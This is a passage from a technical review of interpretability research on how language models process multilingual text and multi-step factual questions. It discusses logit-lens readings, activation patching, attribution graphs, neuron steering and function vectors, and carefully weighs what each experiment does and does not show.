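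$$E(h)^2=\frac{\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v}\cos^2(u_v,h)}{\frac{1}{|V|^2}\sum_{v,w}\cos^2(u_v,u_w)}$$

The denominator scales the measure so that $E^2$ averages 1 over the output words' own vectors. In the 80-layer model, $E$ was only about 20 per cent up to layer 70, even though English dominated the lens output from layer 41. It rose to about 30 per cent as the lens output switched to Chinese. Most of the middle-layer state therefore pointed in directions that hardly affect the logits. Those directions could hold other information, including which language to answer in.

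This makes the shared space plausible but doesn't rule out translation through English. Token energy was only 30 per cent even when the model was about to output Chinese, so a state that encoded an English word might also score low.

An experiment with the Jacobian lens shows that the vectors for English words can affect a Chinese answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a prompt asks in Chinese for the antonym of 小 ("small"), and the model answers 大 ("big"). At intermediate layers, the lens lists the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer. When the researchers swapped the vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长 ("long").

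So the English readings were more than a side effect in this case. But the swap would have the same result under either explanation, since the direction that makes the model likely to say "big" could also represent the concept in every language.

### The model settles the language before the concept

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching to find out at which layer the language and the concept each reach the last position. They paired prompts that differed in both, such as a prompt to translate "book" from German into Italian and one to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the state at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time, for 200 such pairs in the 32-layer Llama-2.

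| Layer of the patch | Typical answer | Language from | Concept from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | 柠檬 (lemon, in Chinese) | Second prompt | Second prompt |
| 12 to 16 | "limone" (lemon, in Italian) | First prompt | Second prompt |
| 17 to 31 | "libro" (book, in Italian) | First prompt | First prompt |

Between layers 12 and 16, the copied state contained the request for Italian but not yet the concept of a book. The later layers then took the concept from the prompt they were processing, which was about a lemon. Patching earlier layers had no effect because both prompts had the same format. Tests with other formats indicated that the state before layer 11 contained information about the format but not the particular translation.

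This is stronger evidence for a class-first order than the patches between reviews and multiple-choice questions, because with "limone" the language changes while the concept stays the same. The earlier patches could not separate the kind of answer from the answer itself.

The state could still carry the operation "translate into Italian" instead of the class of Italian words. Dumas and colleagues suggest that the model may compute a vector that represents this function. Patching from a prompt that only repeats Italian words would help to distinguish the two possibilities, because that prompt requires Italian output but no translation. If the answer were still "limone", the state would carry something closer to the language itself.

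They also replaced the concept while keeping the language. They patched at the last token of the word to be translated, from a chosen layer through all later ones. When the patch started at any layer from 0 to 15, the model gave the Chinese word for "book". Patches that started later came too late, because the last position had mostly finished reading the concept from the earlier token.

Both results would also be possible if the model stored a separate concept for each language, such as a German "book" and a Dutch "book", and learned to translate between each pair of languages. To test this, they averaged the states for one concept over prompts in $k$ different languages. If each state is the sum of a shared concept $z_C$ and a language part $z_{\ell_i}$, the average is

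$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left(z_C+z_{\ell_i}\right)=z_C+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}z_{\ell_i}$$

and the concept survives intact. If the states had no shared part, the average should be a confusing mixture. They averaged over German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian inputs, and the model translated the concept into Chinese more reliably than it did from a single language. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages gave no such improvement. The result held in several other models, including Aya 23, whose developers designed it to be multilingual.

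These are simple, common words in a fixed format. In the workshop version of the study, *How Do Llamas Process Multilingual Text?* (2024), Dumas, Veselovsky and colleagues caution that claims about multilingual text in general need further experiments. The order may also depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues note that parallel work by Fierro and colleagues found the opposite order in factual recall, so the model might not determine the output language first for a prompt like "People in France speak" in another language.

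### Why the lens shows the opposite order

The language appears before the concept in the patching experiment, but in the logit lens the concept appears first, as an English word, and the word in the right language appears only in the last layers. The two orders are compatible because the methods detect different things. Patching lets the remaining layers run, so it can reveal information in any form those layers can use, whereas the lens shows only what already raises the logits of particular words.

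| Approximate depth in the 32-layer Llama-2 | What patching detects at the last position | What the logit lens shows |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 0 to 11 | Neither language nor concept | No relevant word |
| Layers 12 to 16 | The language | No relevant word |
| Layer 17 to the last few layers | The language and the concept | Mainly the English word |
| Last five layers | The language and the concept | The word in the requested language |

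The English word begins to rise at about the depth where the concept reaches the last position, so the methods give consistent results for the concept. Their results differ only for the language, which affects the output from layer 12 onwards but does not appear in the lens until more than ten layers later. During those layers, the language seems to be a class direction that does not show up as any word.

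The members of the class have probably not risen much at that stage. Before the middle layer, the lens's distribution in Llama-2 has an entropy of about 14 bits, compared with 15 if all 32,000 tokens were equally likely. A large rise in all the words of one language would probably have lowered the entropy further. A direct check would compare the average logit of Italian words at layer 14 on prompts that ask for Italian and prompts that ask for Chinese. If the average barely differed, the model would have determined the class before the answer without adding a noticeable class term, and a search for raised members would have missed it.

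### Other dominant languages, and words that skip English

The intermediate language depends on the training data. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) extended the logit lens analysis from single-word tasks to sentences from Wikipedia. When Llama-3 processed Chinese text, the English translation of the next token had a higher probability than the Chinese token itself from layer 17 until layer 31. In Baichuan-2, whose training text is mainly Chinese, English text instead passed through a stage closer to Chinese. BLOOM, whose training data has a more balanced mix of languages, had no clear intermediate language.

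To measure whole languages instead of pairs of words, they estimated how typical each token $w$ is of each language $\ell$ from a large multilingual collection of text, then combined this with the lens's probabilities at each layer:

$$p(\ell\mid h)\;\propto\;\sum_{w\in V}p(\ell\mid w)\,p_{\text{lens}}(w\mid h)$$

This measure covers the whole vocabulary, but a high value for Chinese could still come from one very likely word, as with the total probability of family words.

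Languages can also share a representation inside a model without a readable intermediate language. BLOOM's middle layers had similar states for English and Chinese sentences with the same meaning, although the lens mostly produced symbols with no clear sense. English words in the lens therefore indicate which words lie closest to the shared states, and in some models those states may not be close to any language's words.

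Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, argue that the representations are more English than this suggests. They had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, then checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71 per cent of words in Gemma-2-27b, 69 per cent in Mixtral-8x22B, 55 per cent in Llama-3.1-70B and 41 per cent in Aya-23-35B. Some matches in the other languages are ambiguous because the word, like the Dutch "water", is the same in English.

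In the Llama and Aya models, nouns and verbs often appeared first in English, but function words such as articles and prepositions rarely did. When Llama continued a French sentence about a boat, the words for "water", "lake" and "sun" appeared first in English, while "du" and "le" did not. Part of the difference may come from the method, since "du" has no single English equivalent. But if the model always began with English and then raised every French word in its last layers, "le" should pass through "the" as "soleil" passes through "sun". The layer at which the output language becomes visible therefore seems to depend on the word.

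Schut and colleagues also steered the models towards a topic while keeping the output in a chosen language. They counted a sentence as a success if it contained the target word and remained coherent. Topic vectors from English sentences worked better than those from any other language, including the output language. They argue that if the concept space were truly universal, vectors from all languages would work equally well.

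A shared space could still give this result if the models represent English sentences more precisely, because the English vectors would then contain less noise. Dumas and colleagues got an improvement from averaging across languages, which suggests that such noise matters. Schut and colleagues offer other ways to reconcile the findings. For example, a model may encode a concept in a shared form without using that form to write, or open-ended writing may differ from a task with one correct token.

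### Right concepts and wrong languages

If the concept and the language are separate, a model should sometimes get one right and the other wrong. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where a model finds the concept but fails to express it. They had Aya-23-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct translate 400 words from Spanish, Hindi or Telugu into 36 languages, always with English instructions. They counted a concept as solved if the logit lens gave a correct word for it in any language other than the source language, at any layer before the last.

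More than 90 per cent of the final correct answers had appeared in another language at an earlier layer. The models switched to the requested language mainly in the last four layers. English accounted for 30.7 per cent of the correct intermediate words in Aya and 48.5 per cent in Llama, and most of the rest were in other widely used languages. These results count against the models simply translating through English, and they are consistent with a shared concept lying close to its words in several languages.

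For less common languages, the switch often failed. When the target was Marathi, correct words in other languages disappeared from the later layers without correct Marathi words replacing them. To estimate how much of the total failure this explains, the researchers calculated

$$\text{share due to translation}=\frac{\text{concepts solved at an earlier layer}-\text{final answers correct}}{\text{final answers wrong}}$$

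Suppose a model solves 250 of the 400 concepts at some layer but gives only 100 correct final answers. The share is then 150 of the 300 failures, or half. It exceeded half for 65 per cent of the language pairs in Aya and 78 per cent in Llama. These figures may be too high, because an intermediate word can match in any of dozens of languages at any of many layers, while the final answer is checked once, in one language. A passing association with the right English word would therefore count as a solved concept.

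In *LinguaMap*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) examined the opposite failure, a right answer in the wrong language. They gave Qwen-3-32B questions from MMLU in several languages. When the whole prompt was in the target language, the model answered 52 per cent of questions correctly and used the right language 45 per cent of the time. With the instructions in English and the question still in the target language, accuracy rose to 61 per cent, but the share of responses in the right language fell to 8 per cent.

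They then identified the language of the words that the logit lens ranked first at each layer. In Qwen-3-32B, English dominated whatever the language of the prompt, and the target language began to rise only after layer 55 of 64. When the instructions were in English, the target language never recovered. BLOOM again differed: the target language was prominent in the early layers, weaker in the middle and strong again after layer 20.

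Training only the last two layers of Qwen-3-32B was enough to make it almost always answer in the right language. On school-level maths problems with English instructions, the share of responses in the right language rose from 7 to 99 per cent, and accuracy rose from 57 to 85 per cent. Training the whole model gave similar results, but training randomly chosen layers reduced accuracy to zero on these problems.

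The experiment shows that the last two layers *can* control the output language. It doesn't show that the original model chooses the language there, because the last layers are also the ones best placed to override whatever came before. Tamo and colleagues report that the middle layers kept their shared representations after training, but changing the last layers cannot affect earlier ones on a given prompt, so this result was guaranteed. Their results are consistent with the patching experiments if the request for a language enters the state early and the last layers turn it into words.

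### A visible language name that only some tasks use

On the Chinese antonym prompt, the Jacobian lens also listed the word "Chinese". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests whether such a label is the model's record of which language to write in, using short passages whose language is obvious but never named. After each passage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to name the language, answer a question that depended on it, continue the passage, or detect a change of language within it.

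They then exchanged the lens vector for the passage's language with the vector for another language at every token of the question. Let $V$ be the matrix whose two columns are the vectors for "Spanish" and "French". The swap changes a state $h$ to

$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big),\qquad c=V^{\dagger}h$$

where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, $c$ contains the strengths of the two vectors in the state, and $\sigma$ exchanges those strengths. Everything in the state that is perpendicular to both vectors stays the same. For one Spanish passage, the results were as follows.

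| Task | Original answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" in that language | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway through | Yes | Yes |

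Across eight passages, the model performed all four kinds of task correctly without the swap, and the name of the language appeared among the lens's top three words at comparable rates in all four. The swap changed the answer on essentially every trial when the model had to name the language or use it to work out something else, but had little or no effect when the model had to continue the passage or detect a change of language.

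Answering "Hola" and continuing the Spanish passage both require a Spanish word, so the answer class is the same. After the swap, the model outputs "Bonjour" instead of "Hola" but still continues the passage in Spanish. The label can therefore determine the answer's language when the model has to look up a word by language, but the model has another way to stay in Spanish when it continues a text.

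That other way may use directions that the swap left unchanged, or the passage itself. The swap covered only the question, so the model could still detect Spanish from the original text at later positions. It could also do this when it had to name the language, but there it followed the swapped label. The model evidently uses different information for the two tasks, even when all of it is available.

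The test for a change of language is weaker evidence. The passage contained a French sentence among the Spanish ones, and the model still detected it after the swap. But a model that compared each sentence with the label "French" would also find a mismatch, because most of the sentences were in Spanish. A passage entirely in Spanish would be a better control. If the swap made the model report a change of language there, that would show that the label affects the task.

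A label's high rank in a lens is therefore not enough to show that the model uses the class, even if an intervention has shown that the model uses the same label on another task. Showing this requires a test on the prompt in question. The researchers include one-step factual recall among the tasks that can mostly proceed without the lens's word vectors. So "language" could rank highly on "People in France speak" and play no part in producing "French", even though swapping the country's vector can change such answers.

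A failed swap also doesn't show that the model ignores the class, since the Spanish continuation must depend on some information about Spanish. On the antonym prompt, researchers could swap "Chinese" with "French" and check whether 大 becomes "grand". If the answer stayed in Chinese, they could patch in the whole state from a prompt that asks for a French answer. That state would also include any language signal that the word "French" doesn't capture.

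## Places as intermediate steps, and the signal for the kind of place requested

A model can complete the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" by working out that Dallas is in Texas and then finding the capital of Texas. Before "Austin" appears, it might therefore be possible to detect both Texas, which the prompt doesn't mention, and a signal that the answer has to be a capital. Researchers have changed each separately and observed the effect on the answer.

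### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this prompt through Claude 3.5 Haiku, which answers it correctly. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a more interpretable substitute for the model's MLP layers, made up of 30 million *features*, few of which are active at any one time. The researchers labeled each feature from the texts that activate it most and the words it promotes.

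They then draw an *attribution graph* for the prompt, which shows how strongly the active features influence one another and the output. They remove the features that matter little and group similar ones by hand. The Dallas graph contains these main groups:

| Group | What its features represent or promote | What the group activates or promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | The city in the prompt | The Texas group, and "say Austin" through a shortcut |
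| Texas | Concepts related to the state | "Austin", both directly and through "say Austin" |
| Capital | The word "capital" and the general idea | The "say a capital" group |
| Say a capital | Names of capitals | "Austin", both directly and through "say Austin" |
| Say Austin | The word "Austin" | "Austin" |

Four features in the capital group respond most strongly to the exact word "capital". Others are more general. One is also active on a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong, and another responds to words for "capital" in Turkish, Hindi and Indonesian. The group therefore represents more than the English word in the prompt.

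The Texas and "say a capital" groups both activate the "say Austin" features, so the model combines some of the information about the state and the kind of answer before the final logits. Dallas also activates "say Austin" without going through Texas, so the answer does not depend entirely on Texas. The researchers conclude that the model uses both two-step reasoning and a more direct association at the same time.

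To test the graph, the researchers suppressed one group at a time in the original model by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Suppressing the Dallas group weakened the Texas features but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the capital group weakened "say a capital" but left the Texas features largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that were not capitals.

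They also replaced Texas with another state. They traced the same question about Oakland and found California features where the Dallas graph had Texas ones. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The replacements that had to be activated more strongly were places other than US states, which may fit less naturally into the rest of the computation.

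### Why Texas is not the answer's class

This prompt asks for a capital, and "Texas" is an *intermediate answer*, a specific place that the model needs in order to find another one. It answers "Which state contains Dallas?" and has the same role as "Poland" in a question about Poland's capital. Finding "Texas" before "Austin" in a lens would therefore not show that a class came first.

The "say a capital" group behaves much more like a class signal. It has the same role on the Oakland prompt, although the answer there is Sacramento. Without it, the model stops naming capitals. The strongest evidence is that when Dallas is suppressed, the model no longer identifies the prompt's state but still names a state capital. This is expected if one signal specifies the kind of answer and another specifies the place.

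Suppressing the Dallas group had little effect on the capital route, and suppressing the capital group had little effect on the route through Texas, so neither route seems to depend on the other. The Dallas prompt is good evidence that the model uses a class signal, but it does not show that the class signal forms before the signal for Texas.

These experiments also don't show whether "say a capital" raises the logits of all capitals by similar amounts. The group's label is based on the texts that activate its features and the words those features promote. Calculating the group's class term for state capitals and comparing it with the class term for other large cities would show how broad the signal is. "Say a capital" could instead be the operation of looking up a capital, which would have much the same effects on this prompt.

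### How far to trust the graph

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. The Dallas prompt is one of their published successes, and they think even these cases reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. A feature graph describes the substitute, not the model. Where the two differ, the graph contains error terms that nobody can interpret.

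The method also takes the attention patterns from the original model and holds them fixed, so the graph cannot show why the final position attends to "Dallas" or "capital". If the request for a capital redirects an attention head and so changes what the model retrieves about Dallas, the graph would omit that influence. The two routes could look more independent than they are.

The procedure used in the suppression experiments also guarantees part of their agreement with the graph. While changing a group, the researchers hold activity fixed up to a chosen layer. This blocks indirect effects before that point, so features in those layers have to respond as the graph predicts. The researchers put most weight on changes in the model's answers, which the procedure does not guarantee. By that standard, "Sacramento", the other state capitals and the non-capital answers are stronger evidence than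 the changes in the features.

In a later review, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report a similar graph for Gemma-2 2B, a much smaller model. On the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", features for Texas became active before those for "say Austin", and the graph again included shortcuts from Dallas to Austin. They caution that each graph traces one prompt, so it can show how the model reached "Austin" but doesn't directly show how the model stores facts in general. In many other graphs, error terms are so common that they hide the important parts.

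### The same groups among Llama's neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced the model's own MLP neurons, because a substitute trained to have readable features might impose a tidy structure that the model lacks. For each of 50 questions about state capitals, they calculated how much every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct contributed to the sum of the five largest logits. This sum retains a signal shared by all capitals, which would cancel in the difference between two capitals' logits.

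On the Dallas question, 257 neurons each accounted for at least 0.5 per cent of that sum. The researchers picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which another language model had written in earlier work. These 23 fell into groups for Dallas, Texas, "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found the same categories in a different model with a different method.

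The neurons match their group names only approximately. Of the two neurons in the Dallas group, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One of the "say Austin" neurons has the description "words ending in 'un'". The researchers knew which categories to expect when they chose 23 neurons from 257, so the grouping alone is fairly weak confirmation.

The steering experiments are more convincing. The researchers multiplied the activations of one group at a time by a number between −4 and 4. Steering any group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the changes matched the groups' supposed roles. For example, when the researchers suppressed the Texas group, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state.

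They then steered a single neuron from the "say a capital" group on all 50 questions. Its description is "the phrase 'is' when referring to state capitals". In most examples, varying its activation from zero to twice its normal value could change the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This is clearer evidence than a non-capital answer alone, because it shows that the model still had the right state but gave the wrong kind of place.

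Arora and colleagues interpret the neuron as an operation signal, part of the step that maps a state to its capital. The change to "Texas" fits that reading well, since a model that fails to apply the operation might output the state itself. But a pure class signal could give the same result if "Texas" were the strongest candidate once capitals lost their advantage. If the neuron also mattered on a question about the largest city in Texas (Houston), it would be promoting cities in general and not just retrieving capitals.

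The positions of the 23 neurons don't suggest that the class comes first. In a model with 32 layers, numbered from 0, the two Texas neurons are in layers 6 and 21, the four "say a capital" neurons are in layers 17 to 23, and the "say Austin" neurons are in layers 30 and 31. This set was hand-picked from one question, but it is consistent with a place and a kind of answer developing over overlapping layers and combining near the end.

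### Moving an operation from one prompt to another

The Dallas experiments change parts of a computation that the prompt has already started, whereas a *function vector* starts a computation not requested in the prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, extracted such vectors from prompts that demonstrate a task with examples. For instance, a prompt might list "Italy: Rome" and "Japan: Tokyo", then give "France" without its capital.

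They began by finding the attention heads that carry information about the task. For each task $t$, they calculated the average output $\bar a_h^t$ of every head $h$ at the last token of many such prompts. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that Italy might be paired with Tokyo, and ran the model on these spoiled prompts. On each spoiled prompt $\tilde p$, they replaced one head's output with its average and measured how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rose:

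$$\text{effect}(h)=P\big(y\mid \tilde p,\; a_h:=\bar a_h^t\big)-P\big(y\mid \tilde p\big)$$

They averaged this effect over many tasks and kept the set $\mathcal{A}$ of heads with the largest effects. In GPT-J there were 10 of them, mostly in early-middle layers, and they attended mainly to the answers in the examples. The function vector is the sum of their average outputs on the task:

$$v_t=\sum_{h\in\mathcal{A}}\bar a_h^t$$

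The researchers add the vector to the residual stream at the last position of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy over six tasks, including finding capitals, translating English into French and forming plurals. The average includes only questions that the model answers correctly when given ten proper examples.

| Model and prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
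|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, no examples | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J, shuffled examples | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, no examples | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B, shuffled examples | 52.3% | 96.5% |

With the vector, GPT-J reached 83.2 per cent on countries and capitals alone, without examples. The vector also works in ordinary sentences. GPT-J normally continues "When you think of Netherlands," with tulips, windmills and cheese, but with the vector it writes "you think of Amsterdam".

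This is stronger evidence than a high logit for capitals. A logit reading shows which words a vector favours, but not whether the rest of the model responds to them. The insertion tests that directly, and the same vector has to work with many countries. Because the vector is an average over prompts with different answers, it is very unlikely to contain the answer "Amsterdam", so the country must come from the new prompt and the operation from the vector.

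The shuffled examples also suggest that the vector contains more than the answer class. A list that pairs Italy with Tokyo is wrong, but it still shows that the answers are capitals, which may be why GPT-J does much better with shuffled examples than with none. Adding the vector to shuffled prompts raises average accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. It should help little if it added only the answer class, which those prompts already supply. These averages cover all six tasks, so they do not give the size of the effect for capitals alone.

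Antonyms do not form a class of words, because a word is an antonym only in relation to another, as "small" is to "big". Yet GPT-J's antonym vector produces the right word 48.2 per cent of the time without examples, so it too must specify something to do with the input word, not just a set of permitted answers.

### What remains when only the favoured words are kept

Todd and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the vectors themselves. The top five words for the capital vector were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", all in the answer class. All five are also the largest cities in their countries, so we can't tell from this list whether the vector represents capitals or major cities. The vector for plurals favoured plural nouns, but the one for translation into French gave nonsense.

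To test whether these favoured words explain what the vectors do, the researchers built new vectors that matched the originals only in the lens's output. One version reproduced the probabilities of the top 100 words, and another reproduced those of the whole vocabulary.

| Task, GPT-J without examples | Original vector | Matched to top 100 words | Matched to all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
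| Antonym | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |

For capitals, the top 100 words recover most of the effect. This is compatible with additive recall, in which a vector that raises many capitals combines with information the model already has about the Netherlands. For antonyms and French, the same procedure recovers almost nothing, so raising the whole class may be enough for some relations and useless for others. Scores for the reconstructed capital vectors vary by 15 to 18 percentage points between runs, so the lower score for the version that matches all the words is weak evidence that it works less well.

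A function vector's effect drops sharply when the researchers add it in the late layers. If the vector only raised the logits of capitals, adding it just before the output should still work, because the remaining preference for Dutch words would select "Amsterdam". The drop suggests that later layers have to process the vector before it produces an answer. But the same vector could also have less influence late in the network if the residual stream has grown much larger by then.

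Function vectors can sometimes be added and subtracted like quantities. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one task is to copy the first country, another to copy the last, and a third to give the capital of the first. The researchers combined the vectors for these tasks to make one for the capital of the *last* country:

$$v^{*}_{\text{last capital}}=v_{\text{first capital}}+v_{\text{last copy}}-v_{\text{first copy}}$$

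The difference $v_{\text{first capital}}-v_{\text{first copy}}$ should remove the choice of list position and leave the change from a country to its capital. The combined vector was right 60 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a vector extracted directly from examples of the full task and 32 per cent for the model given ten examples. For translating the last word into French, it was right only 6 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the model given examples. So a model can represent the choice of place and the kind of answer separately enough to recombine them for some operations, but not all.

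Function vectors are extracted from lists of examples, and inserting them is sufficient to trigger an operation. This doesn't prove that the model depends on a function vector when it reads "the capital of the Netherlands is". *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) describes applying the extraction to newer models, constructing function vectors for three Llama 3 models from 100 heads each.

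### Many countries carried forward together

The Dallas graph has one intermediate answer, Texas. A model might instead hold several possible intermediate answers and process them in parallel. Shalev, Feder and Goldstein (2024), in *Distributional reasoning in LLMs*, looked for this in 6,547 questions about celebrities' birthplaces. One type of question asks for the international calling code of the country where a person was born, so the model has to find the country before the code.

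They used the logit lens to obtain scores for 117 countries at each layer, and then tried to predict the model's final scores for the possible answers from them. If $A_1$ is the list of country scores and $A_2$ the list of answer scores, their hypothesis is

$$A_2\approx Q\,A_1$$

where $Q$ is a table of weights that depends on the question type but not on the person. For calling codes, $Q$ has nine rows, one for each possible first digit, and 117 columns. They estimated it from part of the data and tested it on the rest. In Llama-2-13B, the country scores at layer 25 of 40 explained an average of 86 per cent of the variation in the final digit scores. Over all 14 question types and several models, the average exceeded 50 per cent from about two-thirds of the way through the layers.

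The researchers also found that the scores of several countries rise together after the middle layers. In later layers these scores fall as those of the possible answers rise, mostly because of the MLP layers. The order of the ten highest-scoring countries resembles the order of their corresponding answers in the output. The researchers conclude that the model extracts a range of possible countries and applies the next step to all of them at once.

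An invented example shows how this differs from choosing one country first. Suppose that, relative to the average country, the model gives Germany a score of 6 and France and Spain 4 each. Their calling codes are 49, 33 and 34. A model that chose the highest-scoring country first would answer with the digit 4. If each country instead added half its score to the first digit of its code, the digit 4 would get 3 points from Germany, but the digit 3 would get 2 points each from France and Spain and win with a total of 4. Prompts on which the two methods predict different digits would test the hypothesis well.

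In this account, the class is a set of countries with different scores, which differs from a signal that raises every country equally. The regression could not detect an equal rise, because every prompt requires a country at the intermediate step and the rise would act as a constant. The result supports a stage where many countries are active, but as candidates for the intermediate step rather than as the answer class, since the answer is a digit.

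The researchers found that the country scores in middle layers predicted the final answers better, on average, than the answer scores in the same layers did. For calling codes, however, this compares 117 predictors with nine. Each score is a different measurement of the same internal state, and 117 of them may together contain a good deal of information about the final digit, even if the model never uses the countries. Repeating the regression with 117 unrelated words would show whether country names predict the answers better than other words do. The researchers also did not test whether changing the country scores changes the digits.

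In one test, they asked the same types of question about 100 invented people, applied the weights they had estimated from real celebrities, and report that the relation between intermediate and final answers still held. This makes it less likely that the model simply associates each celebrity with the answer, because it cannot have memorised a calling code for a person who doesn't exist. It could still associate the style of a name with a country and, separately, with that country's calling code. Changing the country scores directly would show whether the digits depend on them.

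### Exchanging one place for another

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes interventions of this kind on newer models. Its researchers used the same method that turned "Spanish" answers into "French" ones to swap the Jacobian lens's vector for an unspoken intermediate step with the vector for another item from the same category. On 50 two-step factual prompts, they counted a swap as successful only if the answer that matched the new intermediate step ranked first. The swap succeeded on 54 per cent of prompts in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

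The vector for "spider" might overlap with the vector for "8", and the vector for "ant" with the vector for "6". Swapping the animals would then also swap a little of each answer, which could change the output without any reasoning about legs. But a hidden answer component should take effect at the same depth as a direct swap of the answers, and the researchers found that the swaps of intermediates took effect about 17 per cent earlier. That figure is a median, so overlap could still contribute in individual cases.

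They also tested how much depends on the words that the lens can detect. For 90 two-step prompts, they built a vector for each intermediate step from the model's average states on other prompts that implied it. They then split this vector into a part made from 25 of the lens's word vectors and a remainder. The first part explained only about 10 to 15 per cent of the vector's variance.

| What the researchers swapped | Trials in which the matching answer ranked first |
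|---|---|
| The lens's vectors for the two intermediates | 60% |
| The word-aligned part of the averaged vectors | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the word-aligned part held at its original value | 6% |

The remainder seems to work mostly by changing the word-aligned part in later layers. So the word-aligned part has most of the effect for unspoken intermediates, as it did when the model named an item it was thinking of. This may not hold for class labels, because the table covers only specific intermediate items such as China and France.

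In another experiment, the researchers applied the same France–China swap to prompts that all name France but call for different kinds of answer, such as "the capital of France is", "most people in France speak" and "France is on the continent of". They made the swap at every word position and across a band of intermediate layers. The model answered with China's capital, language and continent, so the swap changed the country but not the kind of answer requested.

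This complements the function vectors, which change the operation but leave the country intact. It does not establish how the model combines the operation and the country. Under additive recall, replacing "France" with "China" could raise the logits of "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia", and a separate class signal could then pick out the one that fits the question. A model that looks up only the requested fact would give the same answers. One could distinguish these possibilities by checking whether the logit of "Beijing" also rises after the swap when the prompt asks about the language.

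The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words. Each category had four questions and four items, giving 12 ordered pairs of items per question and 192 trials in total. The swap put the matching answer first in 76 trials (40 per cent), and in 101 (53 per cent) at double strength. The swap therefore worked better on the three France questions than it did on average.

Most failures occurred when the original item was only weakly present in the lens, as measured by the cosine similarity between the residual stream and the item's vector before the swap. Countries had the highest similarity and were the easiest to swap, while number words had the lowest and swapped poorly. The procedure may partly explain this, because it gives the new item the strength that the old one had. If "France" is barely present, the model receives only a weak "China". That would explain why doubling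 the strength helps, but 91 trials still failed at double strength.

Shortcuts could explain other failures, especially on the two-step prompts. If a model associates Dallas directly with Austin, replacing Texas changes only one of the routes to the answer.

For number words, the researchers offer two explanations. The model may calculate with small numbers in a form unrelated to the words, or its working representation may not align with the lens's vectors for those words. Vectors averaged from the model's own states, like those in the 90-prompt test, could help decide between them. If swapping those vectors redirected the answers where swapping the number words did not, the problem would be the lens's vocabulary.
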